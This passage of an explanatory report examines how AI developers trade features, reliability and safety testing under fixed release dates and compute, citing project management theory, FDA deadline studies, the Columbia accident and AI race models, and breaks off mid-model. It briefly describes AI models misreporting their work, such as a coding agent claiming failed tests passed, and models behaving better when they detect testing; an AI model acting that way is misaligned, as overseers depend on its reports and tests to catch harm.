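# What gives first when AI developers face fixed schedules and compute budgets

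## What an AI developer can trade when time and compute are fixed

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each plans a new model around a release date and a supply of computing power, or compute. These plans overrun, as plans do in most engineering. If the company will not move the date and cannot get more compute, it has to release a model that does less, release one that works less well, or do less safety work. Safety work covers testing for dangerous abilities and behaviour, building safeguards, securing and monitoring models, reporting risks, and the research behind all of this.

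### The project manager's triangle

The standard picture of this problem in project management is the "iron triangle". The project manager Martin Barnes drew it with time, cost and quality at the corners. He told the journal of the Association for Project Management that he included quality because, on early projects, cost engineers looked after the money and planning engineers looked after the time, but nobody was in charge of making sure the end product was any use to the client.

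Software teams often use a different version of the iron triangle. AmbySoft's *The “Broken Iron Triangle” Software Development Anti-Pattern* puts scope, schedule and resources at the corners, and quality suffers when all three are fixed. At least one must be flexible. A team can drop low-priority features when time runs out, extend the deadline, or hire more and better people, though hiring has limits because some work does not go faster with more people.

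Researchers have argued for decades about which version of the triangle is right. *What is the Iron Triangle, and how has it changed?* (2018) searched 109,804 records of project management research from 1970 to 2015 and found that time and cost were part of the triangle throughout the period. The dispute was over the third corner, where the evidence favoured quality over scope. This dispute hardly matters to an AI developer whose time and cost are fixed, because scope and quality are both left to trade.

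Quality needs to be split into reliability and safety, though. Reliability is how consistently a product does what it is meant to do in ordinary use, including accuracy and uptime. Safety concerns the harm that a model can do or help someone else to do. A chatbot that invents a train time is unreliable, while one that gives a stranger correct instructions for making a pathogen is unsafe because it does what the stranger asked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote, makes the same distinction. It lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice under "reliability challenges", and covers loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons under their own headings.

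### The stages of building a frontier model

A developer's staff first collect, clean and filter data. In pretraining, the developer trains a model on that data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not yet a usable assistant. In post-training, developers refine it by training it on chosen examples and using reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the model meets their specification. They also build a product around the model, including filters that block harmful requests and answers.

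The developer then runs the final safety evaluation, fixes any problems it finds, and writes the documentation, chiefly the system card, which is its published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Finally, the developer releases the model and monitors it.

These stages overlap, and some testing happens early. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a model released in May 2026, describes how the company saved "snapshots" of the model at various points in training and assessed several of them for catastrophic risks. Unless otherwise noted, though, the card's results come from the final snapshot, with safeguards in place. After the tests, Anthropic's specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgment about risk.

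Every round of post-training changes how a model behaves, so developers have good reason to test the final version rather than an early snapshot that nobody will release. But the final evaluation can't start until training ends. If training finishes two weeks late and the release date doesn't move, the time left for evaluation and all other remaining work shrinks by two weeks.

Some safety work has been moving to earlier stages of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out measures for three stages: containment during research, alignment tests (checks of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after public release. Two months earlier, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before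 continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, missing safety work would delay training. OpenAI said it was still building towards full safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### A twelve-week example

Suppose a developer has a base model and twelve weeks until launch. The developer plans to spend six weeks on further training, three on evaluation, two on fixes and one on documentation. Training runs into trouble and takes eight weeks, leaving four weeks for six weeks of work. The developer then has four obvious options.

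| Weeks spent on | Original plan | Cut a feature | Ship known defects | Test less | Move the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Evaluation | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fixes | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Documentation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 14 |

Cutting a feature can save less time than expected. If the developer drops the model's ability to operate a web browser, it no longer has to test whether hostile web pages can hijack the model or fix the problems those tests find. But this frees two weeks only if the feature accounts for a third of all the remaining work. If most of the work on the feature was training, that time is already gone, and dropping the feature now frees very little.

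A developer that ships known defects runs the whole evaluation and releases the model anyway, perhaps promising to repair it later. This sacrifices reliability if the model is slow or gets dates wrong, and safety if a simple trick gets past its safeguards.

Cutting testing from three weeks to one can make the project seem back on track, because the shorter tests will probably find fewer problems and the two weeks set aside for fixes may then look generous. Even the full plan was tight. A fix changes the model, so someone should repeat part of the evaluation afterward, and the plan has no time for that.

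Moving the date leaves the rest of the plan alone and puts the cost on the business.

Real releases mix these trades. In June 2026 Anthropic wanted to release a powerful model "both safely and quickly", according to its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), so it set the safeguards to err on the side of caution. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but sometimes caught harmless requests and passed them to a weaker model. Users got the model sooner but lost some everyday usefulness. The successor followed the same pattern in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. The public version blocks some benign uses while the company improves its filters, and only vetted organisations and individuals get direct access to the more permissive version. Restricting access this way reduces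 capability scope, which means what a release can do and for whom.

### Why dates and compute feel fixed

The most obvious pressure comes from rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage. If a company leads by three months, a two-week delay uses up about 15% of that lead, and a six-week delay uses up nearly half.

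More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies described the same constraint when they signed a 2026 petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported their view that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The signatories had a reason to stress this pressure, since they were arguing for government action, but they also work inside these companies and see how decisions get made.

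Launch commitments add to this. Once a company has given customers or investors a date, other teams and firms plan around it, and a delay that would have mattered little if the date were private becomes a public failure.

Compute is rigid for a different reason. Whether developers train on their own chips or rent from specialised providers, they have to commit the money well before the training run begins, and they can't add a second cluster at two weeks' notice. A rented cluster generally costs the same whether it is busy or idle. Another project at the company is often waiting for the cluster, so a run that takes two extra weeks takes that time from the other project.

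Over a longer period, however, AI developers can choose the size of their compute budgets. The 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* covered whether Anthropic was buying too little compute given how soon it expected powerful AI. A company that buys less compute, or plans to use every chip it has, is choosing to leave itself no slack.

Dates are often a choice too, even when they are described as fixed. Ordinary software projects often miss theirs, and AmbySoft cites a survey in which 51% of projects ran severely late or over budget. Frontier developers also move their dates, sometimes by choice and sometimes because events leave them little option. OpenAI paused training after a security breach, as Axios reported, and later published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Anthropic put off its next pretraining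 run, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, though he also called the commercial race to the bottom "very real". As chief executive, he is not a neutral source on his company's sacrifices. Still, "we cannot move the date" usually means that someone has compared moving it with the alternatives and decided that the alternatives are preferable.

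### Less safety work and a less safe product

Choosing an option in the "test less" column may mean releasing a more dangerous model, but it doesn't necessarily. Safety work is what the developer puts in, and it is only loosely related to the safety outcome, which is how much harm the released model goes on to do or make possible.

Faster tests may be just as good. Suppose the developer in the example replaces two weeks of manual testing with software that holds test conversations with the model and grades the replies. Evaluation time falls by two thirds, and the tests might find as much as before, or more. Anthropic already automates part of its testing, and its card for Opus 4.8 reports an automated audit of the model's behaviour alongside tests by outside groups. Longer tests aren't necessarily more reliable either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become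 more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so even three weeks of testing could mislead the developer if the model behaves better in tests than in use.

Test time still matters. The same report warns that risks are not necessarily low when a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, finds none, because testers with limited access or resources often miss flaws. Time is one of those resources. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that competition leads companies to treat safety work as friction, and that when a model passes its tests and causes no incident after release, people take this as proof that both the model and the tests were good. A developer that cut evaluation to one week without an incident can then argue for one week next time, even though it may only have been lucky.

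### A model that misreports its own actions

Reliability and safety problems are easy to tell apart when a model gets a train time wrong or helps someone make a pathogen. The distinction is less clear when a model gives a false account of its own work. For example, a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software by itself, might tell the user that every test passed when its new code had failed.

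The bad code is a reliability problem. The false report looks like one too, since a product that misdescribes its results does not work as intended, and it is also a fairly basic safety problem. People supervise these agents largely by reading their reports, and if the reports are wrong, a supervisor cannot tell a harmless bug from a dangerous action.

Developers' own documents show that there is no settled way to classify failures as problems of alignment, capability or reliability. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic treats failing to report flawed code as an alignment problem, and found that the new model did this much less than any earlier one. In a chapter on whether the model could automate AI research, the same card lists fabrication among the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, as evidence that it is not yet capable enough to pose that risk. Anthropic also covers factual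 hallucinations in its alignment chapter, while the *International AI Safety Report* puts them under reliability.

A workable rule is to classify a defect by who relies on the output and for what. Flawed code on its own is a reliability problem. A false report is a safety problem wherever people depend on the report to catch and stop what the model does. A developer that knowingly ships a model with both problems to meet a deadline has given up some reliability and some safety, and calling the result only a "quality issue" understates the loss of safety.

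### What would show that one variable gave first

"First" could mean earliest or most readily. Showing either requires a record of the plan before the overrun and of what changed afterwards while the rest stayed the same. If the developer in the example keeps its launch date and every feature but runs one week of evaluation instead of three, testing gave first. If it drops the browser in week nine and shortens the tests only in week eleven, scope gave first.

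Outsiders seldom know a developer's original plan, so even a public delay is hard for them to interpret. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether Anthropic had really held anything back, or had just finished a round of pretraining and moved its chips to post-training as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. That is a fair point about incentives, but outsiders still don't know what the schedule was.

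A shorter test period than last time is, at best, weak evidence that a developer cut testing to meet a schedule. The tests may have become faster, or the new model may be a smaller step that needs less testing. Anthropic, for example, concluded that Opus 4.8 was no advance on its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its policy also allows a less detailed analysis of whether a model has crossed a danger threshold when the safeguards for that threshold are already in place.

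*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can affect evaluation, safety margins and release timing, but argues that it does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can have the opposite effect. The effects of competition therefore have to be established in each setting. When an evaluation has been shortened, the most useful evidence of the cause would be internal messages or testimony from the staff involved that link the cut to the launch date, ideally including how many weeks they had originally requested.

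## Why work that nobody sees is cut first, and the evidence from other industries

Anyone can check whether a model was released on time, and customers soon learn whether it writes good code, but few people can tell how thoroughly the developer's staff tested it for dangerous abilities. If they spent one week testing instead of three, the product may seem the same at launch. Economists have a well-developed theory of how people behave when only part of their work is visible. The evidence for it comes from drug regulation, biology, software, ordinary workplaces and spaceflight, and it varies a lot in quality.

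### Paying for the part of the job that shows

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the classic treatment, begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the model, the critics could be right even if the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money, because teachers have limited attention and a reward for one task draws it away from the others.

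Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily tell whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Suppose that a renovation done with no care is worthless even if it finishes on time, and that the builder likes the work enough to put in a certain number of hours for a flat fee. With only the flat fee, the builder doesn't mind how those hours are divided and will follow the owner's wishes. If the owner adds a bonus for finishing on time, every hour spent on care costs the builder money, so the builder spends all the hours on speed. They prove that, under these assumptions, the best contract that combines a flat fee with a rate for measured performance sets the rate at zero.

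That result is extreme because the builder treats all hours as interchangeable. In a more general version, people do some unmeasured work for their own reasons and a bonus displaces only part of it. The best bonus rate is then, in simplified notation:

bonus rate = (B₁ − k × B₂) / (1 + R)

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. k is how much unmeasured work the employee drops for each extra unit of measured work. R is the cost of exposing the employee to luck in the measurement, which is zero if the measurement is perfect. Suppose an extra unit of measured work is worth 3, an extra unit of safety work, which is unmeasured, is worth 5, and each extra unit of measured work displaces 0.8 units of safety work. The top line is then 3 − 0.8 × 5 = −1, so the employer loses by rewarding measured work at all,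 even though that work is valuable.

An AI company that promotes people for shipping on time is in a similar position to the homeowner with the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two solutions, one of which is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to someone else. A company can do this by having a separate safety team, whose members' careers need not depend on the launch. This protects their motivation, but they still have less time for their work when training overruns.

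Employers can also protect neglected work by restricting the work that competes with it, instead of paying for the neglected work. Holmstrom and Milgrom write that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives," and employers use them heavily where performance is hard to assess. A rule that nobody may launch a model until certain tests are complete is one such constraint, and some developers' policies now contain similar release conditions.

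### Which task gets the leftovers

Suppose a developer has 10 units of time before a launch, and visible work, such as training, features and fixes that customers will notice, needs 8 of them. Safety gets the remaining 2. Safety is then the residual, the work that gets only the time or compute left after the fixed requirements are met.

Suppose a developer has 10 units of time, spends 8 on visible features and 2 on safety work, and then loses one unit. If the features still take 8, safety work falls from 2 units to 1, so a 10% cut in total time halves it. If the developer had instead kept safety work at 2 units, features would have fallen from 8 to 7, a loss of one eighth.

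| Total time | Features, if fixed at 8 | Safety, as the residual | Features, as the residual | Safety, if fixed at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The two developers look identical as long as nothing goes wrong. They have the same plan, budget and 20% share for safety, so an outsider who knew only the plan could not tell which of them would cut safety under pressure. They differ in which requirement they treat as fixed. The same arithmetic applies to compute, and to increases as well as cuts. With 11 units instead of 10, the first developer would do 3 units of safety work and could fairly claim to have raised it by half.

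The final safety evaluation comes so late in the schedule that it gets whatever time and compute are left, even if nobody decided that it should. Visible work also tends to have someone waiting for it, such as a sales team or a customer, who will complain if it is missing.

Setting aside a fixed 2 units for safety guarantees time but not results. A team in a hurry could spend them on easy tests or relabel ordinary debugging as safety work.

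### When a tight deadline reduces shortcuts

In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001), Robert Austin of Harvard Business School looked at the choice a software developer faces when a deadline turns out to be impossible. The developer cares about quality but fears that missing the deadline will damage their career. They can admit to being late or take a shortcut that nobody will notice for some time.

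*Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a research summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, describes a team that was installing software in a new factory and knew a failure would be expensive. When the team fell behind, it took a shortcut that it knew would eventually crash the system, but only after its own role had become less obvious. The team met its deadline, and the software failed a few months later, as expected. The shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

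Austin found that adding slack to every deadline, as many managers would, doesn't always work, because the shame of missing a deadline depends on how many other people miss theirs. The software researcher Derek Jones presents Austin's model as a game between two developers, and a simplified version with invented numbers shows the logic.

Slack in a schedule makes emergencies rarer, but it makes each one more tempting to cover up. Suppose a developer loses 10 points of reputation for being the only one late, 2 for being late along with a colleague, and an expected 5 for taking a hidden shortcut. If deadlines are comfortable and the colleague is late only 20% of the time, a developer who admits to being late loses 8.4 points on average (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2), so the shortcut is the better choice. If deadlines are so tight that the colleague is late 90% of the time, admitting it loses only 2.8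 points on average, and the developer has no reason to hide anything.

In this simplified version, tight deadlines help only in a workplace where people already admit to missing them. If the colleague is also secretly taking shortcuts, nobody appears to be late, and the first person to admit it loses the full 10 points however tight the deadlines are.

Austin advised managers to keep two sets of dates. They should add time to their estimates when they plan, and subtract time when they set targets for developers, so that people treat the targets as stretch goals and often miss them. An AI company could do this with its internal milestones, but not with a launch date it has announced to customers. Missing an announced date is rare and embarrassing, and Austin's model predicts shortcuts under those conditions.

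Measurements of real teams don't settle how common this is. Lohan, Acton and Conboy (2014), in *Decision-Making Quality in Software Development*, describe the research on time pressure as often paradoxical. Some studies suggest that groups do better under pressure, and others suggest that they improve up to a point and then get worse. For the claim that groups do better, they cite Austin, whose result comes from a mathematical model.

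### Prevention that earns no credit

The factory team knew it was creating problems for later. Often nobody knows, and the managers who cause the problem believe they have fixed it. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) examines how this happens through more than a dozen detailed case studies in industries including telecommunications, chemicals, oil and cars.

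In Repenning and Sterman's account, output depends on how long people work and how good the process is. They call the quality of the process "capability". It builds up through maintenance, training and improvement, and wears away without them. Managers who need more output this week can get it by skipping maintenance, because the machines that would have been down for servicing keep running. During the "grace period" that follows, output rises and costs fall. Later the machines start to break down, the plant falls further behind, and managers have even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the "capability trap".

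People in the trap have trouble seeing it because they learn the wrong lesson from the grace period. Repenning and Sterman describe a team that needs six more productive hours per person each week. When the manager applies pressure, people find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by quietly dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours and concludes that pressure works, overestimating its effect threefold. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each hid known defects and hoped someone else's would come out first.

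Promotion decisions make this worse. The paper's title quotes an engineer at a car company where managers rewarded people who rescued failing projects, while those who prevented failures had no visible result to point to. One project leader told the researchers that he had risen in the company through heroic rescues.

These are case studies with graphs from simulations of a hypothetical process, so they explain how the trap works but don't measure how often companies fall into it. They are also about productivity, where neglect is probably easier to notice than it is in some AI safety work. A factory that skips maintenance eventually produces less, which gives its managers some chance to learn. If an AI developer skips a test for whether its model can help with a cyberattack, any victims are likely to be outside the company, the attack may come much later or not at all, and nobody may ever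 connect it to the missing test. Other safety work is more like maintenance. A team that puts off building automated tests to save time on one release will need more time to test the next one.

### Drug reviews at the FDA

The best-measured case is drug approval in the United States, because both the deadlines and many of the later problems are on record. Until 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limits on reviewing new drugs. Congress then let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. The agency had to finish nine out of ten reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Drugs that promised a significant advance got a six-month deadline. Others got twelve months, which Congress later shortened to ten.

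Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before their review deadlines later had more safety problems. FDA officials disputed the data and the analysis, and Carpenter's team published a correction. Carpenter then studied the question again with new co-authors and more tests.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first showed that the deadlines affected the timing of the agency's decisions. Among high-priority drugs still under review, the approval rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its sixth-month level. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

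They then followed 337 drugs approved from 1993 onwards, comparing those approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others. They adjusted for the disease, the year, the company's experience and the novelty of the drug. For drugs approved just before a deadline, the odds that the FDA would later add its most serious type of warning were 3.3 times as high, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the second figure is very imprecise. Its 95% range, calculated from the standard errors, is about 1.5 to 32, compared with 1.2 to 8.7 for the warnings.

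The work the agency may have hurried is close to what this theory predicts. Drug labels, which tell doctors about doses and dangers, are finalized at the end of a review, and outside advisory committees also tend to meet late. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried about a rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that advisory committees reviewed fewer drugs after the deadlines took effect. They also found signs that committees reviewed fewer of the drugs approved close to a deadline, but this result was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

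*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, argued that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding factors and contained several clear data errors. After correcting both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and later safety problems. Lanthier and Nardinelli had an interest in defending the FDA, where they had also been among the critics of the 2008 paper, and Carpenter had an interest in defending his published finding.

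Two other studies also had conflicting results. Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 drugs and biological treatments approved from 2001 to 2010, following them for a median of 11.7 years. They found significantly more safety events among those approved near a deadline, as Brennan reported in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (2017). But RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported on a study of more than 200 drugs in which closeness to the deadline did not predict either serious warnings or withdrawals. That study could easily have missed a real effect because its sample included only 11 withdrawals and 30 serious warnings.

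Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia without relying on the FDA's formal deadlines. They found that 18.6% of all approvals came in December, more than twice the average for other months, although no regulator they knew of had a formal year-end target. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States and before Lunar New Year only in Asia. Staff were apparently trying to finish pending work before these dates.

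In the American and European data, drugs approved in these rushes had significantly more reported side effects. Cohen and colleagues checked whether regulators were saving their hardest cases for December, or whether companies were timing their applications to get an easy review, and found no evidence of either. They also found more reported side effects among December approvals in years when the regulator had approved few drugs earlier, which fits with hurried work. These reports are a rough measure, since many side effects go unreported and popular drugs collect more reports. The overall effect on health is also unclear, because faster approval gets useful drugs to patients sooner.

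The pile-up of decisions before deadlines is solid, while the harm that follows is likely but contested.

### Racing to publish protein structures

Drug reviewers have deadlines but no competitors. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, compete with each other because most of the credit goes to whoever publishes a structure first.

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) starts with a model in which scientists choose how long to work on a project before publishing. More time improves the work but increases the risk that somebody else will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush these projects the most and do them worst. This is troubling because these are the projects whose results other researchers most want to use.

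Hill and Stein tested this idea on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that attaches objective quality scores to each structure. Structures with more scientific potential did attract more competition, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them care less about publishing first. If it arose only because important proteins are harder to work on, it should have been about as strong in this group. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

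Anyone who knew the field could look up the quality scores for these structures, but the scientists still rushed because being first mattered more than the scores. Publishing a measure of safety may therefore not protect safety work unless someone with power over the developer acts on it. Formal race models describe how rivalry between AI developers might produce the same result.

### Injuries, software tests and the Columbia accident

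Companies also face financial targets. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017) compared companies' workplace injury records with whether they met stock analysts' profit forecasts. Roughly one worker in 24 was injured each year at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. Companies that barely reach a target are more likely to have strained to get there, and these companies also had heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and maintenance. The study can't show what managers intended. Some companies also land just above a forecast by chance, but this would tend to hide a real effect rather than create a false one.

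In software, DX's *Time Pressure in Software Development*, a summary of a research review, notes that studies reported an effect of time pressure most often in quality assurance. The reviewers thought this might be partly because testing traditionally comes last and gets only the time left after earlier delays. The finding is a count of reports, so it doesn't show how large the effect is, and researchers may simply have looked at testing more often. Experts suffered less from time pressure than novices, and sometimes did better under it.

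The *Columbia* accident is a single case, but investigators had the internal emails and testimony that outsiders usually lack. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that NASA had been under heavy pressure to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Managers had received a screensaver that counted down to the date.

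Foam had also come off during a launch in October 2002. NASA asked for an investigation but launched two more shuttles, the second of them *Columbia*, before it was complete. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers wanted images of the damaged area, but managers did not try to get any. The Board concluded that much of the managers' concern about the foam was that it might affect the schedule.

The deadline was not the only cause. Shuttles had been losing foam since the first flight in 1981, long before anyone set the 2004 date, and NASA had gradually come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The Board could not test whether managers would have asked for the images under a looser schedule. It could show that checking for danger had been competing with a visible date, and that the people responsible for the date had the final say.

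### Reputation, liability and customers

An AI developer has its own reasons to care about safety. A serious accident could ruin its reputation, bring lawsuits and drive away customers, so perhaps its safety work is visible, at least to the people in charge.

Employers and governments can change the incentive to cut hidden work. In Caskey and Ozel's study, the link between profit targets and injuries was weaker where unions were stronger and where a company's insurance premiums rose more sharply with its injury claims. This suggests that managers were less likely to trade safety for profit when somebody was watching or when injuries quickly cost the company money. The scientists in Hill and Stein's study also did better work when their jobs gave them less reason to rush.

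Reputation and liability may not be fast or certain enough to compete with a launch date. The FDA is a useful test because its reputation depends heavily on drug safety. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone can see a missed deadline and that the budget penalty follows quickly, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. Researchers needed years of data on hundreds of drugs to look for that damage and still disagree about whether they found it, so a penalty that depends on people noticing it is weak.

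Reputation also belongs to the company, while individual employees decide how carefully to test. The team in the INFORMS example harmed its client more than a delay would have, but the harm came when nobody was likely to trace the failure back to the team. A chief executive may sincerely want more safety work than employees under deadline pressure have an incentive to do.

Customer pressure protects some kinds of safety better than others. A company whose coding agent deletes a customer's files will hear about it the same day, and fixing the problem wins business. But a customer may be satisfied with a model that helps somebody attack a third party. Liability could cover the third party's losses, but only if somebody can trace the attack to the model and show that the developer should have prevented it.

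### How far AI resembles these industries

AI developers compete with each other, as structural biologists do, and test at the end of a project, as happens in software and drug review. They mostly set their own deadlines, but the December rush among drug regulators suggests that people hurry to meet a date even when nobody has formally imposed it. Like NASA's managers, and unlike drug companies, AI developers largely judge for themselves whether their product is safe enough to launch.

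System cards make part of the safety work visible. A reader can see which tests a developer ran and notice if one is missing, but can't easily tell whether the testers spent two days or two weeks on each test. If Holmstrom and Milgrom are right, publishing a card should encourage developers to run the tests that readers expect to find in it, and may lead them to do less of the slower work that would take up only a line or two.

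Developers can also add filters to a model after release or withdraw it, while NASA could not repair or recall a shuttle in flight. This makes some mistakes much less serious, and a developer may reasonably release a chatbot with a minor flaw that it can fix the following week. But developers can also use the possibility of a later fix as a convenient argument for launching today. That argument does not apply if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the original version.

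Statistics like those for drugs will be hard to collect for AI. Carpenter and colleagues had 337 drugs to compare, and their findings were still disputed at length. There have been far fewer frontier models, each different from the last, and there is no common record of how long the tests took or what harm followed. Most of the evidence on AI therefore has to come from individual releases.

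## What formal models of an AI race predict

A race model is a mathematical model in which competing developers choose how much safety to give up in order to win. Economists have modelled races for patents since the 1970s, but in those models one company's carelessness doesn't endanger the others. Models of an AI race add that shared danger. They show how developers who would all prefer to be careful can end up taking large risks. They can't show how large the actual risks are, because most of their numbers are assumptions.

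### Racing to the Precipice

Much of the later work builds on a short model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The highest score wins, where

score = c − s

In this model, raising a team's safety level slows it down by the same amount. If the winning team's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' safety levels don't affect the outcome because those teams never finish their AIs.

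A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Among companies, enmity is largely commercial. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a firm may prefer a rival's success to a disaster because coming first isn't that big an advantage, or because a disaster would damage the wider economy.

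In one model, each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, teams differ so much in capability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. If µ is close to 0, capability hardly matters and the teams take no precautions.

Suppose two teams are racing, with µ and e both equal to 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong, so each expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.99, its chance of winning rises to about 51% and its AI still works 99% of the time, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.505. The other team has the same incentive, and they keep undercutting each other until another cut would no longer raise the expected payoff.

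To find that point for n teams, consider a small cut in safety, ε. It raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/µ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. For the two teams it gives s = 0.5. Each still wins half the time, but now half of all races end in disaster and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. They have gained nothing on each other.

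Teams choose different safety levels when they know each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. If each knows only its own, in equilibrium each sets its safety level at half its capability, so the stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.45. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows that its rival can score 0.6 by dropping every precaution. To win, it can set its safety level no higher than 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70%. Against a rival with a capability of 0.2, it could set its safety level at 0.7.

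The table gives the chance of disaster averaged over all possible capabilities, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |

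More enmity never lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. For example, if µ is 10 and enmity (e) is 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

Surprisingly, a race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a new reason to take risks.

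### Many rounds, and when regulation helps

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues replaced the single choice of safety level with a long series of development rounds. In each round, a developer works safely or unsafely. Safe work costs extra and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe work proceeds at a faster speed, s. Developers earn a little each round, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. An unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, with a probability that rises with the share of rounds in which it worked unsafely, up to a maximum of p. It may also be caught working unsafely, in which case it earns nothing that round.

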